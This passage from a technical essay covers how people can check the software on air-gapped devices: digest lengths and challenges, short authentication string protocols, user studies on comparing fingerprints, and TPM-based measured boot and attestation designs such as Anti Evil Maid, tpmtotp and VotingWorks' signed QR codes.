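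The constrained machine has to do the slow computation too, which limits how many repetitions are practical. A microcontroller that computes 10,000 hashes a second would need 100 seconds for a million repetitions. Those repetitions would let the engineer drop 20 bits, or five hexadecimal digits, from a digest that only has to withstand an outside attacker. Against a malicious supplier she could drop 40 bits, since each digest bit adds only half a bit of work to the supplier's attack.

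### A challenge chosen after the image is fixed

All these lengths allow for a search that the attacker finishes before the check. An unpredictable challenge makes that search useless. The engineer rolls dice, enters the resulting number c, and the controller displays

answer = first n bits of H(c ‖ image)

An altered image is already in memory when the verifier rolls the dice for the challenge, so its n-bit digest matches the genuine one with probability 2⁻ⁿ. More computing power does not improve those odds, provided the challenge enters the hash at a point that prevents precomputation. With a 20-bit digest, an altered image passes about once in a million attempts.

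This holds only if something correctly computes the answer from the bytes actually in memory. Compromised software that has kept a copy of the genuine image can hash that copy with any challenge, so a longer answer does not solve the self-report problem.

The image must also stay fixed until the answer appears. If an attacker can still change it after seeing the challenge, the search is possible again, but with a time limit. skrysmanski's *Human Data Verification Protocol (HDVP)* describes a tool that helps a user move a certificate to a new computer over an untrusted network. The tool mixes a fresh random value into the hash and gives the user a code of 9 to 40 characters, which by default expires after one minute. An attacker making a trillion tries a second could make about 2⁴⁶ in that minute, so limiting the chance of success to one in a million would take 66 bits.

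A time limit gives less protection as hardware gets faster. In *Manual authentication for wireless devices*, Gehrmann, Mitchell and Nyberg (2004) studied an attacker who sits between two devices while they agree on a key and looks for values that make their short hashes match. They assumed a billion tries a second and a ten-second limit, and concluded that the devices needed at least 48 bits. At a trillion tries a second, the attacker would have about one chance in 28 of finding a 48-bit match in the same ten seconds. In practice the rate would be lower, because each try in this attack also involves a public-key calculation.

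The chance that a bad image passes at least once also grows with repeated checks. If an engineer makes a 20-bit check every week for ten years, that chance is about 1 in 2,000 over the 520 checks. A bad image almost always produces a mismatch, so this matters mainly if she assumes she mistyped the challenge and keeps trying until the values agree.

### Short authentication strings

Cryptographers worked out the same idea for two devices that share no secret and communicate over a channel an attacker controls. The devices exchange any amount of data, and a person then compares or copies a short string to confirm that both hold the same data.

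Gehrmann and colleagues describe a family of such protocols called MANA, for manual authentication. MANA I suits a device with a display and another with a keypad:

1. The devices exchange the data D by radio.
2. The first device picks a random key K of 16 to 20 bits, computes a check-value of similar length from K and D, and displays both.
3. The user types both into the second device, which repeats the calculation on its own copy of D and reports whether the results agree.
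4. The user enters that result into the first device.

The attacker has to choose any false data before the key exists, so the key serves as a challenge. With 16-bit keys and check-values, an attack succeeds less than once in 8,000 attempts, and with 20-bit ones, less than once in 130,000. These bounds are weaker than 2⁻¹⁶ and 2⁻²⁰ because an attacker with enough computing power can search for false data whose check-value matches the true one under several keys.

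MANA II is for two devices with displays. The first device sends the key by radio, and the user compares the key and check-value on both screens. In MANA III, the user types the same random number into both devices. Each device sends a keyed checksum of the data and the number, and reveals its key only after it has received the other device's checksum. An attacker has to guess the number, and if the number has 20 random bits, a guess succeeds about once in a million attempts.

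MANA I fails if an attacker can hold up the short message. Someone who intercepts a voicemail containing the key and check-value can search at leisure for other data that fits them. In 2005, Vaudenay, in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings*, proposed a protocol that tolerates such delays. It uses a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: the recipient cannot see what is inside, and the sender cannot change it. A hash of the contents together with a long random number can serve as one. Alice wants to send Bob a message m, such as her public key:

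1. Alice picks a random k-bit number R_A, and sends m with a commitment to both m and R_A.
2. Bob picks a random k-bit number R_B and sends it to her.
3. Alice opens the commitment, and Bob learns R_A.
4. Alice combines the two numbers bit by bit into R_A ⊕ R_B, the short authentication string, and gives it to Bob over a channel that the attacker cannot alter, such as a telephone call. Bob compares it with his own result.

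An attacker who wants to replace m must send Bob a commitment before she sees R_B, and must send Alice a substitute for R_B before Alice reveals R_A. Whichever she does first, she makes her last choice without knowing one of the two random numbers, so she succeeds with probability of about 2⁻ᵏ.

Laur, Asokan and Nyberg (2005) showed in *Efficient Mutual Data Authentication Using Manually Authenticated Strings* that the protocol is safe only if an attacker cannot turn Alice's commitment into a related one without opening it. The properties Vaudenay named do not guarantee this.

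Each run of the protocol gives the attacker another chance. If Alice's side runs it Q_A times and Bob's side Q_B times, the attacker's probability of success against a k-bit digest can rise to Q_A × Q_B × 2⁻ᵏ. Vaudenay used bank cards as his standard for security, since a thief gets three guesses at a four-digit PIN. With two parties and three runs each, a digest of 15 bits, or five decimal digits, gives the same protection. In a network of about a million devices that each run the protocol about a thousand times, the digest needs 50 bits to keep an attacker's chance against one particular user below 1 in 1,000.

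Internet telephony uses the same principle. *ZRTP* (Zimmermann, 2011) describes a protocol in which a commitment limits an eavesdropper to one guess, so with a 16-bit string the eavesdropper has a 1 in 65,536 chance of going undetected. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (Gu, Jarecki and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding strings of about 20 bits to the key exchange behind Signal and WhatsApp.

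For software attestation, m could be the full 256-bit digest, which a trusted chip in the controller sends by cable to the engineer's own checking device. She would then compare five or six characters instead of 64. A match would show only that the digest arrived unaltered, not that the chip computed it.

### What partial attention costs

A person who compares only part of a digest in effect shortens it. If the engineer checks only the first four and last four of 64 hexadecimal digits, the attacker has to match 32 bits instead of 256. One RTX 5090 could do that in about a sixth of a second. Checking eight digits at each end forces the attacker to match 64 bits, which would take seven months at a trillion tries a second.

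Security drops less when people overlook only a small part of the digest. Signal and WhatsApp show sixty decimal digits in groups of five, half of them for each person's key. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* describes an attacker who matches all but one group in the half belonging to the person she impersonates. She leaves the difference just past the middle, where earlier research suggests that people look least carefully. Matching 25 digits instead of 30 lowers the work from about 2¹⁰⁰ tries to 2⁸³, not counting the repeated hashing. If the apps showed only the first two of their three lines, the same attack would take about 2⁵⁰ tries. The attack works only when people miss the difference, and experiments have measured how often they do.

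An engineer who has time to check only eight digits should choose their positions at random after the controller displays the digest. Suppose an attacker has spent seven months matching sixteen of the 64 digits. If she knew in advance which eight the engineer would check, she could include them in the sixteen and be certain to pass. If the engineer picks the eight positions with dice, the altered image passes about once in 41,000 attempts, because the positions act as a challenge she cannot predict.

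### Lengths for different situations

The lengths below assume that the digest was computed correctly and that the person compares every character. Each word comes from a list of 2,048, so it carries 11 bits. Digit and word counts are rounded up, except that 20 bits is listed as six decimal digits because six already give one chance in a million.

| Situation | Bits | Hex digits | Decimal digits | Words |
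|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed digest, outside attacker, 2⁸⁰ work | 80 | 20 | 25 | 8 |
| Fixed digest, outside attacker, 2¹²⁸ work | 128 | 32 | 39 | 12 |
| Fixed digest, supplier prepares both images, 2⁸⁰ work | 160 | 40 | 49 | 15 |
| Fixed digest, supplier prepares both images, 2¹²⁸ work | 256 | 64 | 78 | 24 |
| Fixed digest, outside attacker, 2⁸⁰ work, hash slowed a millionfold | 60 | 15 | 19 | 6 |
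| Attacker can change the image for one minute after the challenge, one chance in a million | 66 | 17 | 20 | 6 |
| Commit-then-reveal in a large network, one targeted user | 50 | 13 | 16 | 5 |
| Challenge after the image is fixed, one attempt, one chance in a million | 20 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Commit-then-reveal, two parties, three runs each, as safe as a bank PIN | 15 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

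## How people read, compare and enter digests

An 80-bit digest protects the engineer only if she notices when the digest on the screen differs from the one on her sheet. Whether she notices depends on how the machine displays the digest and how closely an attacker has imitated the genuine one.

### What each kind of display can carry

A single light shows one bit at a time. That is enough for a verdict, like the red or green light on McCune and colleagues' fob, but only if a trusted device controls the light. The controller could instead flash its whole digest, but the engineer would have to write down 80 flashes as they came. With eight lights in a row, she would have only ten patterns to copy, which she could mark on a printed grid.

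A seven-segment display, the kind found on microwave ovens, shows one hexadecimal digit per position. A lower-case b differs from a 6 by one segment, and a single dead segment turns an 8 into a 0, a 6 or a 9. The display should therefore briefly light every segment before it shows the digest.

A character display can show any letter, so it can also show digests in Base32, which uses 32 symbols that carry five bits each. Four characters then hold 20 bits, compared with 16 in hexadecimal. If the digest is longer than the display, the user presses a button to move from page to page.

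| Channel | Bits shown at once | Needed for 80 bits | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light | 1 | 80 flashes | 80 seconds |
| Eight lights | 8 | 10 patterns | 50 seconds |
| One seven-segment digit | 4 | 20 digits | 40 seconds |
| Four-character display | 16, or 20 in Base32 | 5 pages, or 4 | 15 to 20 seconds, plus button presses |
| Written words from a list of 2,048 | 11 per word | 8 words | Under 10 seconds |
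| The same words spoken | 11 per word | 8 words | 10 to 15 seconds |
| Picture | About 20 to 123 | One picture at best | 3 to 5 seconds |
| QR code | 136 in the smallest size | One code | A few seconds |

The times for characters, written words and pictures are based on experiments. The other times are estimates that assume one second per flash, five seconds per pattern of lights and two per seven-segment digit.

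Words suit people better than random characters, and a word list can be designed to prevent confusion. In the English list of 2,048 words that many bitcoin wallets use, the first four letters identify each word, so even a four-character display could show one word at a time. Spoken words help when a machine has a speaker but no screen, or when someone reads out the reference value over the telephone. In *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints*, Livsey and colleagues (2021) had 62 people compare words by eye and by ear, and found that comparing by eye led to fewer false alarms.

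A picture can carry much less information than the digest it represents. Random Art, for example, turns a digest into an abstract color image. Hsiao, Lin and colleagues (2009), in *A Study of User-Friendly Hash Comparison Schemes*, generated 3,709 such images from 160-bit digests and found several that looked alike. From the number of repeats, they estimated that the method produces only a few million distinguishable images, equivalent to 21 or 22 bits. An attacker could search through that many in far less than a second if drawing the images were as fast as hashing, but drawing each one took about eight seconds on a mobile device of the time.

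A QR code avoids human misreading. A code 25 squares wide holds a full 256-bit digest, and a phone can compare every bit. VotingWorks, which makes voting machines, uses a QR code for this purpose. But the engineer cannot read the code herself, so she relies on the phone, which may be infected too, to decode it and compare the digests correctly. A dedicated reader with no radio would be easier to trust, and an air-gapped site may not allow phones.

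### Digests that differ almost everywhere

Unless an attacker searches for a similar digest, theirs will differ from the genuine one in nearly every character, and people reject such digests quickly. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* reports an online experiment in which 162 people compared numbers of 20, 40 or 60 digits. When the numbers were unrelated, the median time was 3.2 to 3.4 seconds at every length, which suggests that people stop at the first difference they see.

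It is less clear how often people miss such a difference, because the experiment used the unrelated pairs to detect inattentive participants and discarded everyone who accepted one. This removed 22 of 184 people. There were four unrelated pairs, so the miss rate on these pairs among everyone who finished was at least 3%. Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, excluded 46 of 1,047 people after a similar test with two obviously different values. Many of these people were probably clicking through to collect their payment. Discarding them is reasonable in a study of displays, but a technician at a plant may well be just as inattentive.

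An unpredictable challenge forces the attacker to guess, as long as the altered software cannot compute the genuine answer. If the answer has five hexadecimal digits, a random guess will match all but one of them only about once in 14,000 attempts. A wrong answer will therefore usually look obviously wrong to the person comparing the two.

### Near matches

If the digest is fixed, an attacker has time to search for an altered image whose digest looks similar. At a trillion tries a second, it would take more than a century to find one whose 80-bit digest differs from the genuine digest in only one of its 20 hexadecimal characters. Finding one that differs in two characters would take about 11 months, and in three, less than four days.

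Researchers have simulated such attacks by showing people pairs of values that differ only slightly. Hsiao and colleagues recruited 436 people from university classes in four countries and from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person compared 27 pairs in nine formats. Half the pairs were identical, a quarter were obviously different and a quarter were near matches. The researchers tilted one value in each pair by up to 30 degrees, since people rarely hold two devices straight.

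Dechand and colleagues showed each participant a business card next to a phone and asked whether the 112-bit codes on them matched. Four of each participant's 40 scored comparisons were attacks, in which the false code agreed with the genuine one in 80 bits, including the first 24 and the last 24. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (2017), Tan, Bauer and colleagues tested eight formats on 661 people under what they describe as realistic conditions. Their simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time against the best configuration and 72% against the worst.

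In *Human Distinguishable Visual Key Fingerprints*, Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar (2020) trained a neural network to turn 123 bits into a picture of a landscape. They generated 123 million pairs of pictures from inputs that differed in a single bit. A second network, trained to predict which pictures people confuse, selected 121 of those pairs. People judged the two pictures identical in two of the 121 pairs.

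| Study | Format | How the near match differed | Missed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao and colleagues | Five Base32 characters | Two neighbors swapped, or one look-alike | 14% | 3.5 s |
| Hsiao and colleagues | Three words | One word with similar spelling | 37% | 4.6 s |
| Dechand and colleagues | Hexadecimal, 112 bits | 32 bits in the middle | 10.4% | 11.2 s |
| Dechand and colleagues | Decimal digits, 112 bits | The same | 6.3% | 10.6 s |
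| Dechand and colleagues | Words from a large list, 112 bits | The same, changing whole words | 5.8% | 8.7 s |
| Dechand and colleagues | Generated sentences, 112 bits | The same, changing whole words | 3.0% | 12.3 s |
| Tan and colleagues | 48 decimal digits | Best result of about 2⁶⁰ tries | 35% | 8.1 s (median) |
| *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* | 20, 40 or 60 decimal digits | One group of five digits | 13.2%, 30.9%, 43.5% | 4.9, 5.9, 8.9 s (medians) |
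| Azimpourkivi and colleagues | Landscape picture, 123 bits | One input bit, closest-looking pairs only | 1.7% | 2.7 s |

These rates are hard to compare because each study made its near matches differently. Words did badly in the study by Hsiao and colleagues, who replaced "moons" with "moans", and well in the study by Dechand and colleagues, who replaced whole words and told participants not to look for spelling mistakes. A list whose words all look different would probably give results closer to the second study's, because an attacker could only substitute another word from the list.

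Sentences such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer" had the lowest miss rate of any text format. They also produced false alarms in 1.5% of comparisons, mostly when a long sentence wrapped onto a second line. The advantage of decimal over hexadecimal digits barely reached statistical significance. In a separate experiment with 400 people, Dechand and colleagues found that dividing hexadecimal text into groups of different sizes had no measurable effect on misses. Groups of three or four were the quickest to compare, which suits a four-character display.

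People missed more mismatches in longer numbers partly because of the experiment's design. At every length, the mismatched numbers differed in one group of five digits, which was a quarter of the 20-digit number but only a twelfth of the 60-digit one. A real attacker also has to match more digits when the number is longer. Even so, checking all 64 characters of a SHA-256 digest is probably too much to ask of a user.

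The 1.7% figure for the landscape pictures needs some qualification. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. In tests, the network that selected the pairs missed about a fifth of those that looked identical. The program that draws the pictures is 67 megabytes, about a thousand times the size of the pump controller's entire software image, and it would become part of the trusted computing base. Simpler pictures are less reliable. Azimpourkivi and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues' participants missed 12% of attacks on Vash, a version of Random Art, and 10% of attacks on the text-character picture that OpenSSH, a remote login program, displays.

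Attackers also choose where their digest differs from the genuine one. According to eye-tracking research cited in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, attention is highest at the start of a string and declines toward the end. In preliminary tests by Dechand and colleagues, participants said that changes at the beginning, at the end and at line breaks were easy to spot.

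Cryptocurrency thieves exploit the same habit in a fraud called address poisoning. A thief creates an address that begins and ends like one the victim often pays, then uses a tiny transaction to put it in the victim's payment history. Some victims later copy the wrong address and send money to it. Wallet programs often shorten addresses to their first and last few characters, so these victims may never have seen the part that differed. The fraud is a strong argument against abbreviating a digest on a screen, but it is weaker evidence about how people read digests shown in full.

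### Typing, choosing and setting switches

A person who types a digest into a machine doesn't have to spot differences, because the machine compares every character exactly. But if the engineer types the reference value into the controller she is testing, she reveals the value it should display, and altered software can report a match whatever she enters.

She can safely do the reverse and type what the controller displays into a device of her own that holds the reference value. A typing mistake will almost always cause a false alarm, because a near match would pass only if she misread every wrong character as the right one. The main drawback is the time and patience this takes. On a device with only up, down and confirm buttons, a hexadecimal character takes about five presses on average, so 20 characters take about 100. The same digest in decimal has 25 digits but needs only about 88 presses,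 because each digit has fewer values to scroll through.

Another approach makes the user choose the right value from several. SafeSlinger, an app for exchanging encryption keys, shows the correct set of three words alongside two other sets and requires the user to pick one before continuing, so nobody can get through by pressing "yes" without looking. Tan and colleagues found that this method performed poorly, although it had seemed effective. This is probably because people pick the option most like the value they were given, and an attacker's near match will be the closest of the three. If the machine under test supplies the wrong options, altered software can also make them look as different as possible from the user's value.

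Switches work well for entering a challenge because they stay where the engineer sets them, so she can check them against her dice before starting the calculation. A 20-bit challenge needs twenty on-off switches or five sixteen-position rotary switches. She may still set one wrongly or read the row from the wrong end, but either mistake makes a genuine machine give a wrong answer and doesn't help an altered one. Entering a challenge, unlike entering a reference value, doesn't give the machine the answer it should display.

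### When almost every check succeeds

The engineer may check controllers for her whole career without finding an altered one. This makes her worse at detecting attacks than the people in the experiments, who saw one every few minutes. When Dechand and colleagues varied the number of attacks in their preliminary tests, participants who saw attacks often were far better at detecting them. Even the highest miss rates in the table may therefore be too low for routine inspections.

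Many people do not check digests at all, or do not know how. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* cites Gutmann, who asked two large organizations with several thousand computer-literate users whether anyone had ever verified the fingerprint of a remote login server through a separate channel. Staff could not recall a single case. Livsey and colleagues cite an experiment in which 21 of 28 computer science students failed to verify another person's key in Signal. The wording of the on-screen question also matters. In a trial run for *The Effect of Length*, 17 of 60 people accepted at least one pair of unrelated numbers when the screen asked whether "Alice and Bob's messages" were safe. The researchers changed the question to "Do the numbers match?"

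False alarms make the problem worse. People rejected about 0.9% of identical 20-digit pairs in that experiment. At that rate, an engineer who checks one genuine controller every week would mistakenly see about five mismatches in ten years, and would have good reason to assume that the next one was also her mistake.

A supervisor could counter this by occasionally giving her a sheet with two wrong characters in the digest and seeing whether she reports it. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners watch. The supervisor should keep a record of the altered sheets and reveal each one immediately afterwards, so that nobody dismisses a real mismatch as another test.

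Having a second person compare the digests helps more than having the same person compare them twice. In the 60-digit group of the length experiment, 31% of participants missed all four near matches they saw. If everyone had been equally likely to miss each one, fewer than 4% would have done so. Some people are evidently more likely to miss differences than others, perhaps because they don't read the middle of the number, and they would probably miss the same difference again. The two people should work separately, since someone who watches a colleague check each page may assume that the colleague has read it carefully.

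### Reading 80 bits on a four-character display

Suppose the pump controller has only a four-character display and shows its 80-bit digest in hexadecimal on five pages. The reference value on the sheet is

7C41 09E6 B25D F830 4A9B

and the altered controller, after its attacker's 11-month search, has the digest

7C41 09E6 B52D F830 4A9B

The two differ only on the third page, where 2 and 5 have changed places.

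1. The engineer folds the sheet so that she cannot see the reference value. She rolls a die to choose the page to start from and rolls again if she gets a six. The attacker then cannot know which page she will read last, when her attention is lowest.
2. The display shows the page number for a second and then the four characters, which stay until she presses the button. She copies them into the box with that number on a blank form. After page five she goes to page one, until all five boxes are full.
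3. She unfolds the sheet and compares it with her form one box at a time, ticking each box that matches.
4. A colleague does the same on a new form, without seeing hers.
5. If either of them finds a difference, they read that page again together. If it still differs, they take the controller out of service and keep both forms. If it now matches, they record the mistake and repeat the whole check once.

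Comparing the boxes should take about 18 seconds, based on the 3.5 seconds that Hsiao and colleagues measured for five characters. Copying the characters and pressing the button might take another 40 seconds, so each person needs about a minute.

The closest figures for the chance of missing the swapped characters are the 14% for five Base32 characters, the 13.2% for 20 decimal digits and the 10.4% for hexadecimal text. One person would therefore miss this near match about once in eight attempts, and two people would both miss it about once in 60 if their mistakes are independent. Copying the digest before seeing the reference value should lower the error rate, but the estimate doesn't include this effect because people in these experiments compared two visible values. It also leaves out the effect of years of uneventful checks, which would raise the error rate.

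Roughly 1% to 2% of these two-person checks would raise a false alarm on a genuine controller, and step 5 should resolve most of these alarms in a few minutes. If no colleague is available, the engineer can type the characters from her form into her own checking device.

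## Hardware that measures the software before it runs

An altered controller can display a stored copy of the genuine digest, so two people may compare all twenty characters correctly and still accept it. One remedy is to measure the software before it runs, using code that it cannot change.

### From fixed code to the operating system

Joanna Rutkowska, a security researcher, describes how a PC can do this in The Invisible Things' *Anti Evil Maid* (2011):

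1. A small program in memory that nobody can rewrite runs first. It hashes the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer.
2. The BIOS hashes the machine's configuration, the firmware on add-on cards and the first sector of the disk, which contains the start of the bootloader.
3. The bootloader hashes the rest of itself, the operating system's kernel, the files the kernel needs at startup and the options it will start with.

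Each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before starting it. An altered bootloader can report a false hash for the kernel, but the BIOS has already recorded the bootloader's hash, and software cannot remove it from the TPM's running registers.

The TPM has several registers, which reset whenever the machine loses power. In *Anti Evil Maid 2 Turbo Edition* (2015), the developer Matthew Garrett lists what they record. Register 0 covers the firmware, register 1 the firmware's settings, register 2 the firmware on add-on cards, and a later one the bootloader. Because these records are separate, the owner can decide which changes should matter.

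Measured boot keeps a record of the software a computer starts, but does not block any of it. Secure boot, which many computers also use, refuses to start software without an approved signature.

The record is only as trustworthy as the code at the start of the chain. Rutkowska warns that some manufacturers keep this code in ordinary rewritable memory. An attacker who can rewrite the code can send the TPM the hashes of the genuine software, and every later check will pass.

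Some processors can also start a new chain of measurements while the computer is running. In Intel's version, called TXT, an instruction resets a reserved set of registers and measures a program before starting it. This is meant to remove the need to trust the BIOS, but Rutkowska's team showed that an attacker who compromised the BIOS could defeat TXT.

An altered operating system could misreport the record, as mjg59 (2020) points out, so the machine has to show a person something that they can check and that altered software cannot imitate.

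### A bootloader that displays the digest

The simplest design suits a device with one fixed program, such as the pump controller. A bootloader in protected memory hashes the program and shows the digest before the program starts.

The BitBox02, a hardware wallet (a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys), has an optional setting that makes the bootloader show the firmware's 64-character hash at every start, with a countdown, before it starts the firmware. BitBox tells users to compare all 64 characters with the value in the official release notes. At the speed Dechand and colleagues measured for hexadecimal text, that would take about 26 seconds. A user who runs out of time can unplug the device and start again.

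The correct reference value depends on the firmware version, which of two models the user owns and whether the device has the Bitcoin-only edition. It differs from the hash of the downloaded firmware file and from the hash of an unsigned build. BitBox therefore tells users to check that they have the right reference value before they treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering. If the values still differ, users should stop using the device and contact support, and should not try to fix the mismatch by reinstalling the firmware from another source.

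According to BitBox, a matching hash confirms that the installed firmware is the same as the published reference. It doesn't independently verify the published source code, for which BitBox has separate instructions, or establish that the device and wallet are secure in every respect. The bootloader also checks the firmware's signature at every start, whether or not it displays the hash.

The user has to trust the bootloader, the processor and the screen, since the displayed hash covers only the firmware. Someone with physical access who replaced the bootloader, or swapped the whole device for a look-alike, could make the screen show the published digest. The user also reads the version number and release notes on the computer the wallet is plugged into, which could show a false reference value if it is infected. A printed sheet from another source avoids this second problem.

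Updates are easy because each release has a new published value and the device stores no secret that depends on the old one. This seems the most practical design in this section for an air-gapped controller, provided the manufacturer has made the bootloader impossible to rewrite.

### Secrets that only the expected software can obtain

Unlike a published digest, a secret can be displayed only by someone who knows it. A TPM can seal a small piece of data, meaning that it encrypts the data and later decrypts it only if chosen registers have the same values as before.

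Rutkowska used sealing to defend against the "evil maid" attack, in which someone with access to an unattended laptop, such as a hotel cleaner, alters its startup software to capture the owner's disk passphrase. With her program, Anti Evil Maid, the owner seals a secret phrase or photograph. If the laptop shows this secret at startup, the expected software must have started, and the owner can safely enter the passphrase.

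Rutkowska deliberately left out a warning for when the check fails, because altered software would not display it. The owner has to notice that the phrase is missing.

The phrase is the same every time, which makes it open to replay. An attacker can start the untouched laptop, copy the phrase from the screen, and then install altered software that displays it. Rutkowska offers two remedies:

- The owner can keep the sealed phrase on a USB stick, so that the laptop alone cannot show it. An attacker who secretly copies the stick can still obtain the phrase.
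- The owner can set a TPM password, without which the chip will not release the phrase. An attacker could capture the password with a false prompt, but that prompt could not then show the right phrase. The owner should treat its absence as a sign of attack and start from a backup stick with a different phrase.

The password works only if the owner reacts correctly. mjg59 describes malware that captures a disk password, displays a message that the computer must restart to finish installing updates, and then removes itself so that the next start looks normal. The owner must therefore treat any restart before the phrase appears as an attack, even though most such restarts will be harmless.

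Qubes OS's *Anti evil maid (AEM)* warns that using a USB stick means connecting it directly to the most privileged part of the system, which a malicious stick could compromise.

Garrett's alternative, tpmtotp, replaces the fixed phrase with a changing code. It uses TOTP, the method behind the six-digit login codes on many websites. The laptop and the owner's phone share a secret, and each combines it with the current time to calculate a code. The laptop's copy of the secret is sealed, so the laptop can calculate the right code only if the measurements match. The owner compares the two codes before entering a passphrase. The phone needs no network connection.

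An old code is useless, and a random guess succeeds about once in a million attempts, roughly the same odds as with a 20-bit challenge. The time of day in effect replaces the engineer's dice as the source of the challenge, but the laptop gets the time from its own clock. The design therefore has to prevent an attacker from setting the clock ahead to collect codes for later use. The clock on an air-gapped machine also drifts, which would cause false alarms.

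Garrett's first version was a prototype with known gaps. The common bootloader of the time did not measure the kernel or its startup files, so an attacker could alter those without changing the registers. A device with direct access to memory might also have read the secret while the processor was using it. Later projects addressed parts of this:

- *Tpmtotp* describes a version that runs from the boot ROM of a ThinkPad laptop, because the original ran only after the computer had loaded its kernel from disk.
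- *tpm2-totp* uses a newer type of TPM that calculates the code internally, so the secret no longer has to enter the computer's main memory at startup.
- Heads, a replacement firmware for laptops, shows the code first and then asks for a passphrase. The TPM releases the disk key only if the passphrase is correct and the firmware is unmodified.

All of these rely on the TPM and on the code at the start of the chain. *TPM sniffing* explains that someone with physical access and suitable equipment can obtain a secret that the TPM releases without a password. Adding a user password is one defense. Rutkowska also describes a relay attack that no phrase or code can stop. The attacker moves the laptop's real circuit board elsewhere and connects the keyboard and screen to it by radio, so the owner sees the correct answer from a machine under the attacker's supervision.

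Sealing also shows less than a digest comparison, because it shows only that the software has not changed since the owner sealed the secret. A controller that had already been altered by then will pass every later check, so the engineer would have to verify the software some other way before sealing the secret.

Updates are the main nuisance, and even changing the order in which a computer looks for startup disks can make the phrase disappear. mjg59's *A short introduction to TPMs* calls including the firmware's settings in the seal "probably overkill", but says that leaving out the firmware itself lets an attacker replace it. The owner has to seal the secret again after each intended change, and Arch Linux's *tpm2-totp(1)* lists a command for this. The owner should first check the new software against a reference value, because resealing after a malicious update makes that update look normal.

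According to 3mdeb's *TrenchBoot Anti Evil Maid for Qubes OS* (2023), Anti Evil Maid had hardly changed since early 2018 and effectively worked only on older Intel machines. 3mdeb (2023) demonstrated it with a TPM 2.0 in September of that year.

### A signed statement in a QR code

Election officials need to check many machines that other people also handle, so a secret phrase for each machine would be impractical. Their tools have also been poor. Princeton CITP's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* describes one manufacturer's hash checker that reported a match when the user forgot to enter a reference value. The manufacturer also insisted on running the check itself.

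The QR code on VotingWorks' machines contains a statement signed by TPM. VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* gives the format:

| Field | What it tells the person checking |
|---|---|
| Prefix | That this is a signed hash message |
| System hash | Which software image the machine has |
| Software version | Which release the machine reports |
| Election ID | Which election the machine is set up for |
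| Current timestamp | When the machine made the statement |
| Signature | That the machine's TPM key signed all the fields above |
| Machine certificate | That VotingWorks recognizes the key, and which machine it belongs to |

The system hash is the root hash of a Merkle tree over the read-only parts of the disk. It is part of the kernel's startup options, which the TPM measures together with the kernel and bootloader. VotingWorks' *System Integrity* explains that the TPM will use its signing key only if these measurements match the expected values. An altered file no longer matches the root hash, and changing the root hash to fit the file changes the TPM's measurement, so the TPM will not use the key.

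A person scans the code and opens VotingWorks' checking website. The site verifies the machine's certificate using VotingWorks' root certificate and checks the signature with the public key in the machine's certificate. It then displays a success message, the fields and the machine's ID. The person should still compare the system hash with the one recorded when the official software was built. VotingWorks' *Secure Boot Signing* describes the company signing that software while staff from the test laboratory SLI watch.

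She depends on VotingWorks for both the root key and the website. Whoever holds the root key could certify a signing key that isn't in a TPM, and whoever controls the website could make it report success for any code. Her phone could also report a false success. The dependence on the website seems avoidable, because the format is public and an election office could write its own offline checker. The dependence on the root key would remain unless another organization also signed the certificates.

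The code also contains no challenge from the person checking, so an altered machine could display an earlier genuine code or one from another genuine machine. She therefore has to check the timestamp and the machine ID. Her own watch and a label fixed to the case are better references for this than the machine's display, which VotingWorks suggests using, because altered software controls that display. An attacker who could set a genuine machine's clock ahead could prepare codes with later timestamps, as with tpmtotp.

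Updating the software image changes the measurements, so the old signing key should stop working, and the machine presumably needs a new key and certificate. Updates to a voting machine must also be tested. SLI Compliance's *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (2026), written for federal certification, reached its third version in August 2026.

### A light that the main processor cannot control

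Some hardware wallets show the result with a light. The bootloader hashes the firmware and sends the digest to a separate security chip, which turns the light green only if the digest matches a stored value. The firmware cannot turn on the light because the light is not wired to the main processor. The chip still depends on the bootloader for a correct digest, so the design must prevent software that runs later from sending a digest in the bootloader's place.

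Some TPMs have output pins that can do a similar job with a light connected to one of them. The owner sets a rule that the pin may change only if the registers have the expected values, and the operating system tries to switch on the light at each start. This costs little and doesn't require the user to compare anything, but someone who can open the case can easily defeat it by connecting the light to a battery, which makes it glow whatever software is running.

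After an update, someone has to give the chip a new value to expect. Anyone who can do that can make the light turn green for any software, so the chip has to require authorization, such as a PIN.

General-purpose devices rarely have lights of this kind. In *Initializing trust in smart devices via presence attestation*, Ding and Tsudik note that a manufacturer would have to reserve a light or port entirely for security, and doubt that manufacturers would want to.

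### Using the person to detect a relay

Without such a light, a phone's user cannot tell whether the security hardware answering a challenge is in her own phone. *Presence attestation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017) addresses this in two steps. A trusted laptop first establishes that it is communicating with some genuine security hardware, and the user then helps establish where that hardware is.

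For the first part, the laptop encrypts a random number and a new key so that only the security hardware can read them. The hardware replies with a signature over the number and a keyed hash of the small program it has just started, which the researchers call the trust anchor. The anchor and the laptop now share a key that malware on the phone doesn't know.

For the second part, the anchor reports something about its surroundings, protected by that key. It reads the sensor directly and prevents other software from writing false data into the sensor's memory. There are three schemes:

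- **Location:** The anchor reports its GPS position. The laptop marks this on a map, and the user checks that she is there. An accomplice's phone nearby passes, and GPS may not work indoors.
- **Scene:** The user photographs an object of her choice, or a number she has just written down, and checks that the laptop shows the same picture. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues' objection to photograph schemes applies here.
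- **Sight:** The user points the phone's camera at the laptop, which displays a random picture and measures how long the anchor takes to capture it. In the prototype, she also checks that the captured picture matches.

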